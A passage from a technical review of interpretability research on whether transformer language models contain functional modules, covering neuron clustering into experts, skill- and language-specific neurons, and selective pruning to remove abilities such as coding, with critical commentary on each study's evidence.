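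If the groups are real, they might be useful for something other than speed. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, tried splitting a layer into experts before fine-tuning, in the hope that the model would learn a new task better if it used only the relevant ones. They clustered the keys of each layer into groups, usually 64, and used each group's average key as the router. For an expert with n neurons, the score is

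x·(k₁ + … + kₙ)/n = (x·k₁ + … + x·kₙ)/n

which is the average match between the input and the expert's keys. The router therefore needs no parameters or training of its own. In most experiments they selected a quarter or half of the experts and converted only one or two layers near the end of the model.

They mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the attention layers, so the feed-forward weights stayed the same. The only difference from ordinary fine-tuning was which neurons were active.

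| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary LoRA | With clustered experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Eight language tasks | 84.35 | 85.09 |
| GPT2-XL | Eight language tasks | 84.61 | 85.45 |
| Llama2-7B | MMLU, general knowledge | 46.96 | 47.58 |
| Llama-30B | MMLU, general knowledge | 56.18 | 57.11 |

The gains are consistent but small. Qiu and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 65.7 to 73.3, for T5-Base trained on six tasks at once. But two tasks account for 6.8 of those 7.6 points, so the result is weak evidence about the method in general.

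In a more informative control experiment, they fine-tuned BERT-Large on six tasks with either clustered or random groups of neurons, and varied which experts they left on. The figures are changes in average score compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Groups | Highest-scoring experts on | Only the other experts on | Lowest-scoring experts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered keys | +0.92 | −0.20 | −0.48 |
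| Random | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.34 |

Switching off part of the layer helped only when the neurons were clustered into groups and the intended router was used, so the gain isn't a general benefit of sparsity. About three-quarters of the 0.92-point gain comes from two tasks with fairly small training sets, and on one of them the scores varied by more than 1.6 points between the three runs. The team also chose the number of layers and experts from several options, an advantage the ordinary model did not have.

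The random control changes both how the neurons are grouped and how well the router works. Unrelated keys largely cancel out when averaged, so a random group's average key is a poor predictor of what its neurons will do. The random groups may therefore have failed because of the router rather than because their neurons don't belong together. Zhang and colleagues had tested almost the same router without fine-tuning the model around it, and found that clustered keys did worse than random groups on SST-2 and MNLI. Testing a trained router with both kinds of group would have separated the two explanations.

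The benefit appears to arise during fine-tuning. When Qiu and colleagues merged the experts back into an ordinary layer after fine-tuning, the gain remained, but splitting the layer only after ordinary fine-tuning brought almost no gain. They suggest that the unselected neurons carry knowledge that interferes with the new task, and that leaving them inactive leads to better updates elsewhere. The selected experts contained only about 43% of the active neurons, so the converted layer approximates the original poorly during training, and the rest of the model learns to work with a different layer.

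Converting more layers into experts reversed the benefit. On four tasks, GPT2-XL scored 80.1 with its best conversion, 78.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, and 78.2 with every other one of its 48 layers converted. If every layer consisted of distinct modules that clustering could recover, converting more layers should not have reduced accuracy.

### Converting current models

Newer conversions start from gated models of several billion parameters, which are less sparse than T5, and much of the effort goes into recovering the performance lost in conversion. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, note that earlier conversions typically required retraining on hundreds of billions of tokens. One of these, LLaMA-MoE, assigned neurons to experts at random and relied on further pre-training to restore performance. After that much training,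 any specialisation in the experts may be new, so it reveals little about the original dense model.

Pei and colleagues record which neurons are active on only a small set of sample texts, place some in shared experts that always run, and divide the rest into experts that a router selects. They derive the router from the recorded activations instead of training it, so the model can be used immediately or after light fine-tuning. The shared experts address a problem seen in T5-Small, where some groups were needed for most inputs, so routing them had little benefit.

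Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *DOT-MoE*, let training decide which neuron goes where. Each neuron has an adjustable score for each expert. A standard procedure turns the scores into a provisional assignment by rescaling them until every neuron has been handed out once and every expert has received 128 neurons:

Mᵢₑ = uᵢ exp(Aᵢₑ/τ) wₑ

Here A holds the scores, and Mᵢₑ is the share of neuron i that goes to expert e. The factors uᵢ and wₑ enforce the two totals, and a smaller τ concentrates each neuron's share in fewer experts. The program then rounds the shares so that each neuron belongs to exactly one expert. Training leaves the model's own weights frozen and adjusts the scores and the router together, mainly to keep the converted model's predictions close to the original's.

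For Llama-3-8B this took 3,500 steps, or less than three hours on eight H100 graphics processors. With about a quarter of the experts active, which halves the parameters in use, the converted models kept 90% of the original performance. The loss is larger than in T5, as one would expect from the measurements of Szatkowski and colleagues, who found that only about half of Llama-3.1-8B's activations can be removed before accuracy drops by 1%.

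| Method applied to Llama-2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Experts selected for each token (DOT-MoE) | 7.99 | 53.9% |
| Best permanent removal of whole parts (DISP-LLM) | 9.84 | 46.3% |
| Two of every four weights removed (Pruner-Zero) | 10.52 | 54.7% |

All three methods use about half of the parameters at a time. Choosing neurons afresh for each token clearly beats permanently removing whole parts of the model, which is further evidence that different inputs need different neurons. But Pruner-Zero, which deletes individual weights without looking for modules, scores slightly higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

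Bamba and colleagues also rebuilt single layers with three earlier conversion methods, and found errors between 2 and 41 times as large as those from their own method. They attribute the larger errors to grouping neurons by their inputs or activations and ignoring what each neuron adds to the output. This is a fair criticism of co-activation groups, because a neuron can be very active while its value vector barely affects the output.

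However, the learned groups are not necessarily closer to natural modules. The procedure forces all experts to be the same size, and part of the training objective rewards using them equally often, although some experts in T5-Small were used much more than others. A neuron may be assigned to an expert because that expert had room. Since the router is trained at the same time, it can also adapt to groups whose neurons have little in common.

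In *MLPMoE*, Novikov (2025) slices a dense layer into "experts" without searching for related neurons, then adds up their outputs. This leaves the result unchanged because the layer's output is already a sum over its neurons. In a model with 8 billion parameters, he then removed about 20% of the feed-forward parameters without retraining, while keeping perplexity within about 2% of its original value.

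## Neurons and experts that track a particular function

Converting a layer into experts can save computation even if nobody knows what any of the experts does. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons that track particular functions, then checked whether those neurons share experts. They examined the encoders (the half that reads the input) of T5 and Google's Switch Transformer. They divided T5 into experts by MoEfication, while Switch Transformer, a relative of T5, has a built-in mixture of experts in every second block. Both had 16 experts per layer for most of the study.

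### How well a neuron predicts a function

The team turned each of their 576 functions into a yes-or-no question about a text and collected examples of both answers.

- The 529 semantic functions ask which of two senses a word has in a sentence, with 100 sentences for each sense.
- The 39 factual functions ask whether a statement of one relation is true. Swapping one of the two names in a true statement at random produced the false ones.
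- The eight task functions come from seven standard datasets, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence is grammatical.

For each neuron, the team ranked the texts by the neuron's highest activation in each and computed the average precision of the ranking. Suppose three of six sentences use "bank" for the side of a river and three use it for a place that holds money, and a neuron's activations put them in the order river, river, money, river, money, money. The share of river sentences among those ranked so far is 1/1 at the first river sentence, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average precision is 0.92. A neuron can also signal a property by staying low, so the team scored the reversed ranking too and called the better of the two scores the neuron's predictivity. It is 1 for a perfect neuron and about 0.5 for a useless one.

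With 200 sentences and several thousand neurons, at least one neuron unrelated to the function would score above 0.6 by chance. But the best neurons in the trained models scored clearly higher than the best in models with random weights. The best scores rose from layer to layer for tasks but varied little with depth for word senses and facts.

The team then listed the top 1% of neurons in each layer for every function. With random weights, two such lists shared about 1% of their neurons, as expected by chance. In the trained models, lists for functions of the same type overlapped much more than lists for different types. But factual and task lists also overlapped more than expected by chance, so some neurons rank highly for both types.

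As with probing in general, high predictivity does not show that the model uses the information. Once the model represents a review as positive, any later neuron whose key aligns with that representation will predict the answer. The rise in task scores with depth is consistent with this. Taking the highest activation also lets one token decide the result, so a neuron that responds only to "awful" would predict negative reviews fairly well.

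### Do predictive neurons share experts?

For each type of function, the team counted how many entries on the top-1% lists were neurons from each expert. They called an expert functional if random scattering would produce a count that high less than 0.1% of the time. The table gives the share of experts that were functional.

| Model | Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
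| T5 with random weights | Random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5 | Random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5 | MoEfication | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer | Random | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer | Built-in experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

A quarter of the random groups in T5 passed the test for word senses because the test assumes that the lists are independent, but many of them share neurons. Under that assumption, each of the 16 groups in a layer of 3,072 neurons would hold about 1,025 places on the 529 semantic lists, give or take 31. One neuron that appears on 150 lists is enough to push its group over the threshold.

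Random groups in the trained model are therefore the fairer baseline. Compared with these groups, MoEfication multiplies the share of functional experts by 17 for tasks and by 3.5 for facts, but raises it by only a third for word senses. Most of the apparent clustering of word-sense neurons comes from neurons that are good at many word senses.

The grouping method also explains part of the result, because MoEfication groups neurons that respond to similar inputs, and neurons active on the same texts will predict the same properties. The T5 result thus shows that some patterns of co-activation match functions people can name. But 88% of the experts had no surplus of task neurons. They may serve functions outside the list, which the team acknowledges leaves out syntax and the structure of longer texts. The team also notes that real modules could differ in size or contain smaller modules, and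 that their version of MoEfication works only on ReLU models.

In a Switch Transformer that the team trained, the experts' specialisation seems to partly follow vocabulary. Functions that concerned similar words tended to share experts in the lowest mixture-of-experts layer, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the correlation was close to zero in the higher layers.

### Disturbing the experts

To test whether T5 depends on these experts, the team divided each layer into 96 experts and ranked them by their predictivity for four tasks. They then added strong random noise to the activations of the top-ranked experts in the last four layers. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, or about 3% of all experts, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to about the level of random guessing.

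Disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually predictive neurons, but only when more than 6% of neurons were disturbed. The team concludes that neurons in an expert cooperate. But redundancy would have the same effect. If neurons come in pairs that do the same job, disturbing both neurons in one pair does more harm than disturbing one neuron in each of two pairs.

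The experiment also doesn't test for selective harm. Accuracy fell on the four tasks used to rank the experts and on five others, and the team did not check whether T5 could still recognise facts or tell word senses apart. The comparison with random neurons shows that the chosen experts matter, but without a comparison with randomly chosen experts, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy was due to their function.

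The Switch Transformer sends each token to one expert per layer, so the team limited which experts the router could choose in the last four layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 128 examples of each task.

| Task | All experts | Without functional experts | Functional experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 72.11 | 72.96 | 73.14 |
| MNLI | 53.94 | 50.94 | 56.24 |
| MRPC | 75.83 | 75.18 | 77.24 |
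| RTE | 65.66 | 65.30 | 65.43 |
| QNLI | 75.16 | 76.19 | 78.34 |
| QQP | 77.14 | 76.80 | 78.26 |
| SST-2 | 92.79 | 92.10 | 92.53 |
| Average | 73.23 | 72.78 | 74.45 |

The functional experts did better than an equally large set of other experts on all seven tasks, so the difference is probably real. But it averages only 1.7 points, and nearly half of it comes from MNLI. Scores on most tasks varied by one to four points between the eight runs. Removing the functional experts lowered the full model's score by less than half a point, and scores on CoLA and QNLI rose. Fine-tuning may have enabled the remaining experts to perform the same functions, but if so, they were already close to being able to.

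### When the groups form

The team also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps, saving a copy every 5,000. For each function, they ranked a layer's experts by the average predictivity of their neurons and compared each copy's ranking with that of the next copy. The expert rankings reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the rankings of single neurons stabilised only after about 75%. The team concludes that a transformer first forms a coarse modular structure and that the functions of individual neurons settle later.

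An average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron, but random groups stabilised later than the real experts, which suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation. This control is weaker than it looks, though, because random groups all have nearly the same average, so tiny changes can reorder them. A high correlation between neighbouring copies means only that the ranking is changing slowly, and small changes could add up over the 34 copies that remained after 15% of training.

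The share of functional experts is better evidence for early structure. In T5, it rose quickly and then stayed fairly steady, even though the team had derived the groups from the finished model. Neurons that ended up in the same group apparently had related functions early in training.

### Neurons that predict the answer to a task

Some neurons predict the answer to a task about as well as the whole model does. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT. They froze its weights and trained soft prompts, which are artificial token vectors placed before a text to make the model perform a task. For each neuron, they computed the average activation at a soft-prompt position, then read activations above that average as one answer and activations below it as the other.

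On IMDB film reviews, the best neuron had an accuracy of 92.0%, compared with 91.6% for the model itself and 58.0% for the best neuron in a network with random weights. When classifying tweets as positive, neutral or negative, a small classifier that combined the best neurons had an accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the model.

A neuron that performs as well as the whole model almost certainly doesn't contain the skill. Its activation is measured at a position where attention has already brought together information from the review, so it may only reflect a result computed by other parts of the model. When the team used activations on the review's own tokens, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

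The ablations are more informative. Adding noise to the most predictive neurons lowered accuracy much more than adding it to random ones. Adding noise to neurons found with other sentiment datasets also lowered accuracy on tweets much more than adding it to neurons found with unrelated tasks. This second result is evidence of selective harm, which the T5 experiment did not provide.

In another test, Wang and colleagues fixed 98% of the neurons in the top nine layers at their average activations and retrained the soft prompts. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 film reviews and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. For simple classification, a few neurons in those layers are nearly enough. The team selected neurons one by one, so the results support functional specialisation but don't show that the neurons form modules. The results also come from a single small model, as Wang and colleagues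 acknowledge.

### Neurons for particular languages

Languages are easier to tell apart than skills. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in seven languages. They divided each of the seven rates by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₇ and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, summed over the languages

A neuron that is active only on French has an entropy of 0. The entropy is 0.69 for a neuron that is equally active on French and Spanish and never active on other languages, and 1.95 for one that is equally active on all seven. The team selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after excluding those that were rarely active whatever the language.

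"Language-specific" is a loose label. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages can still count as language-specific. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that the method depends heavily on its thresholds.

Switching off the neurons for one language mostly raised perplexity in that language. GPT-4 also rated answers from LLaMA-2 70B on a scale from 1 to 10.

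| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

The neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the harm is less selective in these scores than in the perplexities. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French, Spanish and Vietnamese scores by about a point each, but the Japanese score by only 0.12. Vietnamese is not related to French or Spanish, but all three use the Latin alphabet.

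Other results from Tang and colleagues also suggest that the neurons for a language partly reflect its writing system. Chinese and Japanese, which have many characters in common, shared about a quarter of their neurons. When the neurons for Simplified Chinese were switched off, the model answered one question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same entropy measure but calls such neurons "language-associated", a more cautious term.

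The neurons' location fits this reading. Of the roughly 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, about 7,000 were in the second layer, and each of the last four layers had over 1,000. Layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. The neurons are therefore concentrated near the model's input and output. The small network studied by Csordás and colleagues was similarly divided according to its inputs and outputs.

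Raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their usual level on Indonesian text increased the share of replies in the right language from 40% to 99%. The rating for content hardly changed, from 4.16 to 4.28. So these neurons strongly influence which language the model writes in, while the content seems to depend mostly on other neurons.

### Modules found without labels

All these studies begin with functions that the researchers chose. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm find the functions. They recorded the feed-forward activations of three Qwen2.5 models on 7,000 prompts. The algorithm sorted the neurons into K groups and the prompts into K matching groups, so as to maximise

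(average activation within matching groups) × (a score for balanced group sizes)

It moves each neuron to the group where the move raises this product the most, does the same with each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Groups can span all the layers of the model. A language model then reads the prompts that activated each group most strongly and suggests a name for the group.

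With 10 groups, one was named for algorithmic programming. With 20, debugging and systems software had separate groups. But with five, the names included "Short, Direct Queries" and "Non-English Language Content", which describe the form of a prompt more than an ability.

The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the lack of overlap between modules is an assumption of the method. Yu and colleagues say they made this assumption to simplify the problem, and that neurons may take part in other functions too. Their chart of average activations shows each group responding mainly to its own prompts, but the algorithm maximises this pattern and would find some version of it even in noise.

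A fairer test used 1,400 new prompts from seven categories, such as mathematics and translation. A simple classifier predicted each prompt's category from the average activation of each group. With 15 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, and 14% for guessing. The groups therefore carry information about the type of prompt, but the paper does not report a comparison with random groups, which might also do fairly well. The team also did not disable any neurons, so, like other results based only on prediction, this one does not show that the model uses the groups to process each type of prompt.

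### Units that every task needs

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are active across many kinds of task, the opposite of specialised neurons. They gave a model four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and one in Chinese, and kept the units that were among the most active on all four. Then they set the top-ranked units to zero, a few more at a time, until the model collapsed. They call the units in the smallest set that caused a collapse "keystone neurons", although some are coordinates inside attention layers.

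In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 30 selected units out of 1,245,184 to zero reduced accuracy to zero on benchmarks for all four abilities and raised perplexity on web text from 9.7 to 1,939. Setting 30 random units to zero reduced accuracy by at most about two points. Repeating the search with different prompts found largely the same units, with an average overlap of 74% to 97% depending on the model. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, replacing the units' activations with their mean also reduced accuracy to zero, so the units do more than supply a constant.

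However, zero accuracy is hard to interpret. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked an answer would score about 25%. A model that scores zero has stopped giving usable answers. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy also fell to zero on every benchmark, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the model could still predict text quite well. Ji and colleagues describe this as losing all capabilities, but Qwen3-8B may have lost the ability to produce an answer while keeping many of its other abilities.

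A model could still have modules if its specialised groups all relied on the same few units to pass information along. But this shared dependence makes ablation harder to interpret. If a group chosen for mathematics contains a keystone neuron, disabling the group will destroy the model's mathematical ability along with everything else. The highly ranked experts in T5 could have included such neurons, which might explain why disturbing those experts harmed performance on every set of tasks the team tried.

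## Removing a skill by pruning feed-forward or attention neurons

Zhang and colleagues showed that T5 depends on its task experts, but they did not show whether it could lose one ability and keep the others. A test of this should also cover attention, to determine whether any specialisation is specific to feed-forward layers.

After early pruning experiments, Nicholas Pochinkov tentatively suggested that feed-forward layers are task-specific, while attention heads do more general work. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) then compared the two by trying to make models bad at code but keep them good at ordinary text.

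### Scoring neurons on two kinds of text

Their method, selective pruning, needs a sample of text to forget and a sample to retain. For each neuron, one computes the average size of its activation a on both samples, ignoring the sign:

score = (mean |a| on the text to forget) / (mean |a| on the text to retain + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text has a score of about 6. One that averages 3 on both has a score of about 1, even though it is more active on code than the first. The program deletes the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recomputes all the scores in the pruned model, and deletes another 2%, repeating this until no neurons are left after 50 steps. It recomputes the scores because other neurons may take over the function of deleted ones. In practice, recomputing worked only slightly better than using the original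 scores throughout.

The score doesn't measure the size of a neuron's contribution. A feed-forward neuron adds a vector of length |a| × |v| to the residual stream, where v is its value vector, but |v| cancels out of the ratio. A neuron that averages 0.02 on code and 0.002 on general text scores nearly 10, so the program would delete it before either of the neurons above, even if it hardly affects the output.

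An attention neuron is one entry of z, the weighted sum of value vectors that an attention head computes before its output matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) describes deleting a feed-forward neuron as setting one column of the layer's output matrix to zero. An entry of z can be deleted the same way, by zeroing its column in the head's output matrix.

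Pochinkov and Schoots took their general text from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and removed the parts labelled as coming from GitHub. Their code samples came from GitHub. They computed the scores from 100,000 next-token predictions.

### How to read a pruning trajectory

After each step, the researchers measured how often the model's top prediction was the actual next token. A pruning trajectory plots the percentage drop in this accuracy on code against the drop on general text, with one point per step. It starts at zero on both axes and ends in the opposite corner, where the model can no longer predict either kind of text. If pruning harmed both abilities equally, the points would lie on the diagonal. The further the curve rises above the diagonal, the more separable the two abilities are.

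In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model in the study, pruning that reduced accuracy on general text by 5% reduced accuracy on code by about 35%. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%, accuracy on code had fallen by around 80%. Coding ability declined gradually, whereas one might expect it to disappear suddenly if it were a single module.

The largest gap along the trajectory is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show how much pruning harms performance outside the target skill. A gap of 60 percentage points could mean losses of 80% on the target skill and 20% elsewhere, or of 65% and 5%, and an engineer would much prefer the second. The summary is also the largest of 50 measurements, so even random pruning would usually produce a gap above zero.

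### The direct comparison

The table shows the largest gap for four models of similar design. The first two columns of figures use ordinary accuracy. The other three come from a separate test with 20 pruning steps. That test excluded the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons | Feed-forward, rarer tokens | Attention, rarer tokens | Whole heads, rarer tokens |
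|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 65.6 | 37.6 | 15.1 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 65.6 | 35.0 | 15.1 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | – | – | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 18.9 |

In OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, pruning feed-forward neurons separates code from general text clearly better than pruning attention neurons does. In Pythia, a model from the research group EleutherAI, there is practically no difference on either measure. (OPT and Galactica have identical figures in two columns, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

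Pruning whole attention heads worked worst, even though heads are separate units by design and would be the obvious candidates for modules in attention. The parts of attention that serve code more than other text seem to be spread across heads.

Feed-forward pruning remained selective when accuracy was measured without the most common tokens. This rules out the explanation that pruning lowered accuracy on code just by removing neurons that predict line breaks, brackets and indentation, which are frequent in code. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text in the format of code.

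Python was much harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. This is partly an artifact of the test, because the broader code dataset includes Python, so a model that forgets Python must also get worse on code. The rest of the difficulty may arise because many of the deleted neurons serve features that programming languages share.

The advantage of feed-forward neurons may not hold for other tasks. When the goal was to forget general text and keep code, mean absolute activation was no longer the best way to choose feed-forward neurons, and some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random selection. For toxic language, deleting 6.5% of attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. This shows that attention neurons can be selective enough to be useful, but there was no matching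 test with feed-forward neurons to show which type works better for this task.

### Coordinates that can be rotated

The comparison may be unfair to attention because its computations are not tied to individual coordinates. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which neuron carries which information. An attention head has no such function between its value and output matrices, so one can rotate the coordinates of z in any way and adjust the two matrices to match without changing the head's output.

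Suppose z has two entries and equals (1, 1) on code and (1, −1) on general text. Both attention neurons have an average size of 1 on both kinds of text and a score of about 1, so selective pruning has nothing to remove. After a rotation by 45 degrees, z is (1.41, 0) on code and (0, −1.41) on general text, up to the choice of sign. The first neuron is now active only on code and the second only on general text, although the head computes the same thing as before.

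Pochinkov and Schoots tried one such change of coordinates, using singular value decomposition to find the directions that a head's matrices amplify most, but it brought no benefit. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but the directions a head amplifies most are not necessarily those that distinguish code from other text.

Attention neurons also lack a function that sets weak responses to zero. Many have activations that peak sharply at zero, but often with a long tail or a second peak, so the average size of their activations is a less precise measure of when they matter. A standard block also has only a quarter as many attention neurons as feed-forward neurons, which limits how selective pruning can be. Pythia has the same ratio, though, so the number of neurons alone can't explain why pruning feed-forward neurons works better in the other models.

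The method also leaves a head's query and key matrices unchanged, though other deletions can affect its attention pattern indirectly. If heads specialise in which tokens they attend to, pruning the coordinates of z would be a poor way to find that specialisation.

### The dropout explanation

Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with 10% dropout, and Pythia was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make models more redundant and therefore less separable, but they found the opposite. They proposed that dropout makes individual neurons more task-specific, possibly by discouraging superposition, in which one neuron takes part in several features.

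In the table, the results for rarer tokens support this idea better than those for ordinary accuracy. For rarer tokens, the attention gap is almost the same in all three models and only the feed-forward gap is much lower in Pythia, as one would expect if dropout had made the feed-forward neurons of the other two more separable. With ordinary accuracy, Pythia's feed-forward gap is about 11 points below the average of the other models, but its attention gap is about 9 points above theirs. The proposal doesn't explain why attention neurons should be *more* separable in a model without dropout. Pythia was also trained on different data from the others, the Pile itself, so a single model without dropout can't isolate the cause.

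Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained otherwise matching models with and without dropout, and their results suggest the opposite. They edited facts in BERT with MEND, a method that turns training gradients into weight edits, and the edits succeeded more often in the version without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which makes its knowledge less localised. However, a second editing method showed no difference, and Hase and colleagues had already found that a successful edit is little evidence of where a fact is stored.

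Both proposals could be right. Suppose dropout produces five neurons that all do the same job for code and nothing else. Each would have a high score, so selective pruning would delete all five and separate code cleanly from other skills. An edit that changed only one or two of the copies would fail. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) similarly describes dropout as an incentive to encode information redundantly and in line with particular coordinates. But these are coordinates of the residual stream, and alignment with them need not make feed-forward neurons more specialised.

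A direct test would be fairly easy because Liu and colleagues have already trained versions of Pythia-1.4B with and without dropout. These are the same size as the Pythia model in the table. If selective pruning separated code much better in the version with dropout, that would be strong evidence for the explanation.

### Subjects in Mistral 7B

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied the same kind of scoring to many types of text, not just code, but only scored the feed-forward neurons of Mistral 7B. They deleted neurons until accuracy on one type of text had fallen by 20%, which required deleting 3.4% of the neurons on average. They then measured the effect on the other types and on the subjects of MMLU.

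Some side effects made sense. Deleting the neurons for medical research papers made the model worse at anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Others are harder to reconcile with the idea that each subject has its own module. Deleting the neurons for legal text had only a modest effect on questions about professional law, and deleting those for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings more than deleting the neurons chosen for the proceedings did.

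The most useful control was a copy of Mistral with random weights. For each pair of text types, the team measured how many selected neurons the two types shared. The pattern of overlaps was similar in the random and trained models. The team interprets this as a sign that training refines a structure already present at the start. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar tokens, which activate similar neurons in any network.

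Only the changes from the random model are therefore evidence of learned specialisation. Most overlaps between unrelated types of text shrank with training, while overlaps between related types, such as medical abstracts and full medical papers, stayed the same or grew. This is modest evidence that training separates subjects, and it comes from a comparison with a single set of random weights.

Pochinkov and colleagues also divided each layer into 128 experts by clustering the keys, as in MoEfication. The neurons selected for a type of text were more concentrated in a few experts than they were in the random model, which supports modularity as well as specialisation. The selected neurons matched the experts best in the early and late layers. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons in roughly the same layers, so some of these experts may also reflect the form of the text more than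 its subject.

The team ran a parallel experiment on a vision transformer. Pruning for one class of animal often harmed accuracy on similar classes, as with fish and aquatic mammals. Pruning was also less selective when they aimed to cut accuracy on the chosen class by 80% instead of 50%. They suspect that the attention layers, which they left intact, still supplied enough information to recognise the class.

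### Programming and mathematics

Selective pruning works less well when both skills are demanding. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried it on Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Pruning could make the models forget school mathematics and still write Python. But when the researchers tried to remove Python and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even with 0.01% of the neurons pruned.

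The team attributes this to neurons that both skills share. In Gemma-2b, for example, they found two neurons that respond strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. It is at least as plausible that pruning removes neurons the model needs for every kind of task. In Llama-3-8B, 0.01% of the feed-forward neurons is about 46 neurons, and Ji and colleagues made a closely related model collapse by silencing 30 units that are highly active on every kind of task. If a few such units are somewhat more active on code than on mathematics, selective pruning could delete them early and damage far more than programming.

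Pochinkov and Schoots had seen a similar collapse in Llama 2 7B. Deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons reduced toxic outputs and lowered the MMLU score only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second deletion of the same size, the score fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pruning attention neurons alone did not cause a collapse, so although feed-forward layers may have more neurons that can be removed safely, the model cannot function without some of the others. This complicates the usual advice to leave attention intact. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), for example, removes only feed-forward neurons because earlier work found that changes to attention do more damage.

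Li and colleagues proposed two alternatives to deletion. The first, Neuron Adjust, records how each neuron's input to the nonlinear function varies on both kinds of text. If the current input v looks more typical of the skill to forget, the program will probably replace it with

v′ = μᵣ − σᵣ(v − μ_f)/σ_f

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and r and f stand for the text to retain and to forget. With a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 on mathematics, and a mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2 on code, an input of 6 becomes −1. The neuron can go on working normally on mathematics, which deletion would prevent. In the team's tests, this preserved other abilities better than selective pruning, as one would expect if many neurons serve several skills.

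The second, Key Space Detection, treats a layer's activations as a point in space and draws a box around the points that belong to the unwanted skill. If a new prompt's point falls inside the box, the program refuses to answer. On most tasks, performance on the unwanted skill fell by over 80% and performance on other skills by less than 10%. However, the method leaves the skill in the model and only blocks replies that would use it.

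The clean separation also doesn't imply a module. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the box had to reach 15 standard deviations from the mean in every direction to contain nearly all the mathematics prompts, and no code prompts fell inside until it reached 20. A prompt is outside the box if any of the layer's 14,336 neurons exceeds its limit, so one unusual activation per code prompt would be enough to separate the two skills. The team also measured activations at the last token of each prompt, where the two datasets might differ in format.

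### Damage to whole weight matrices

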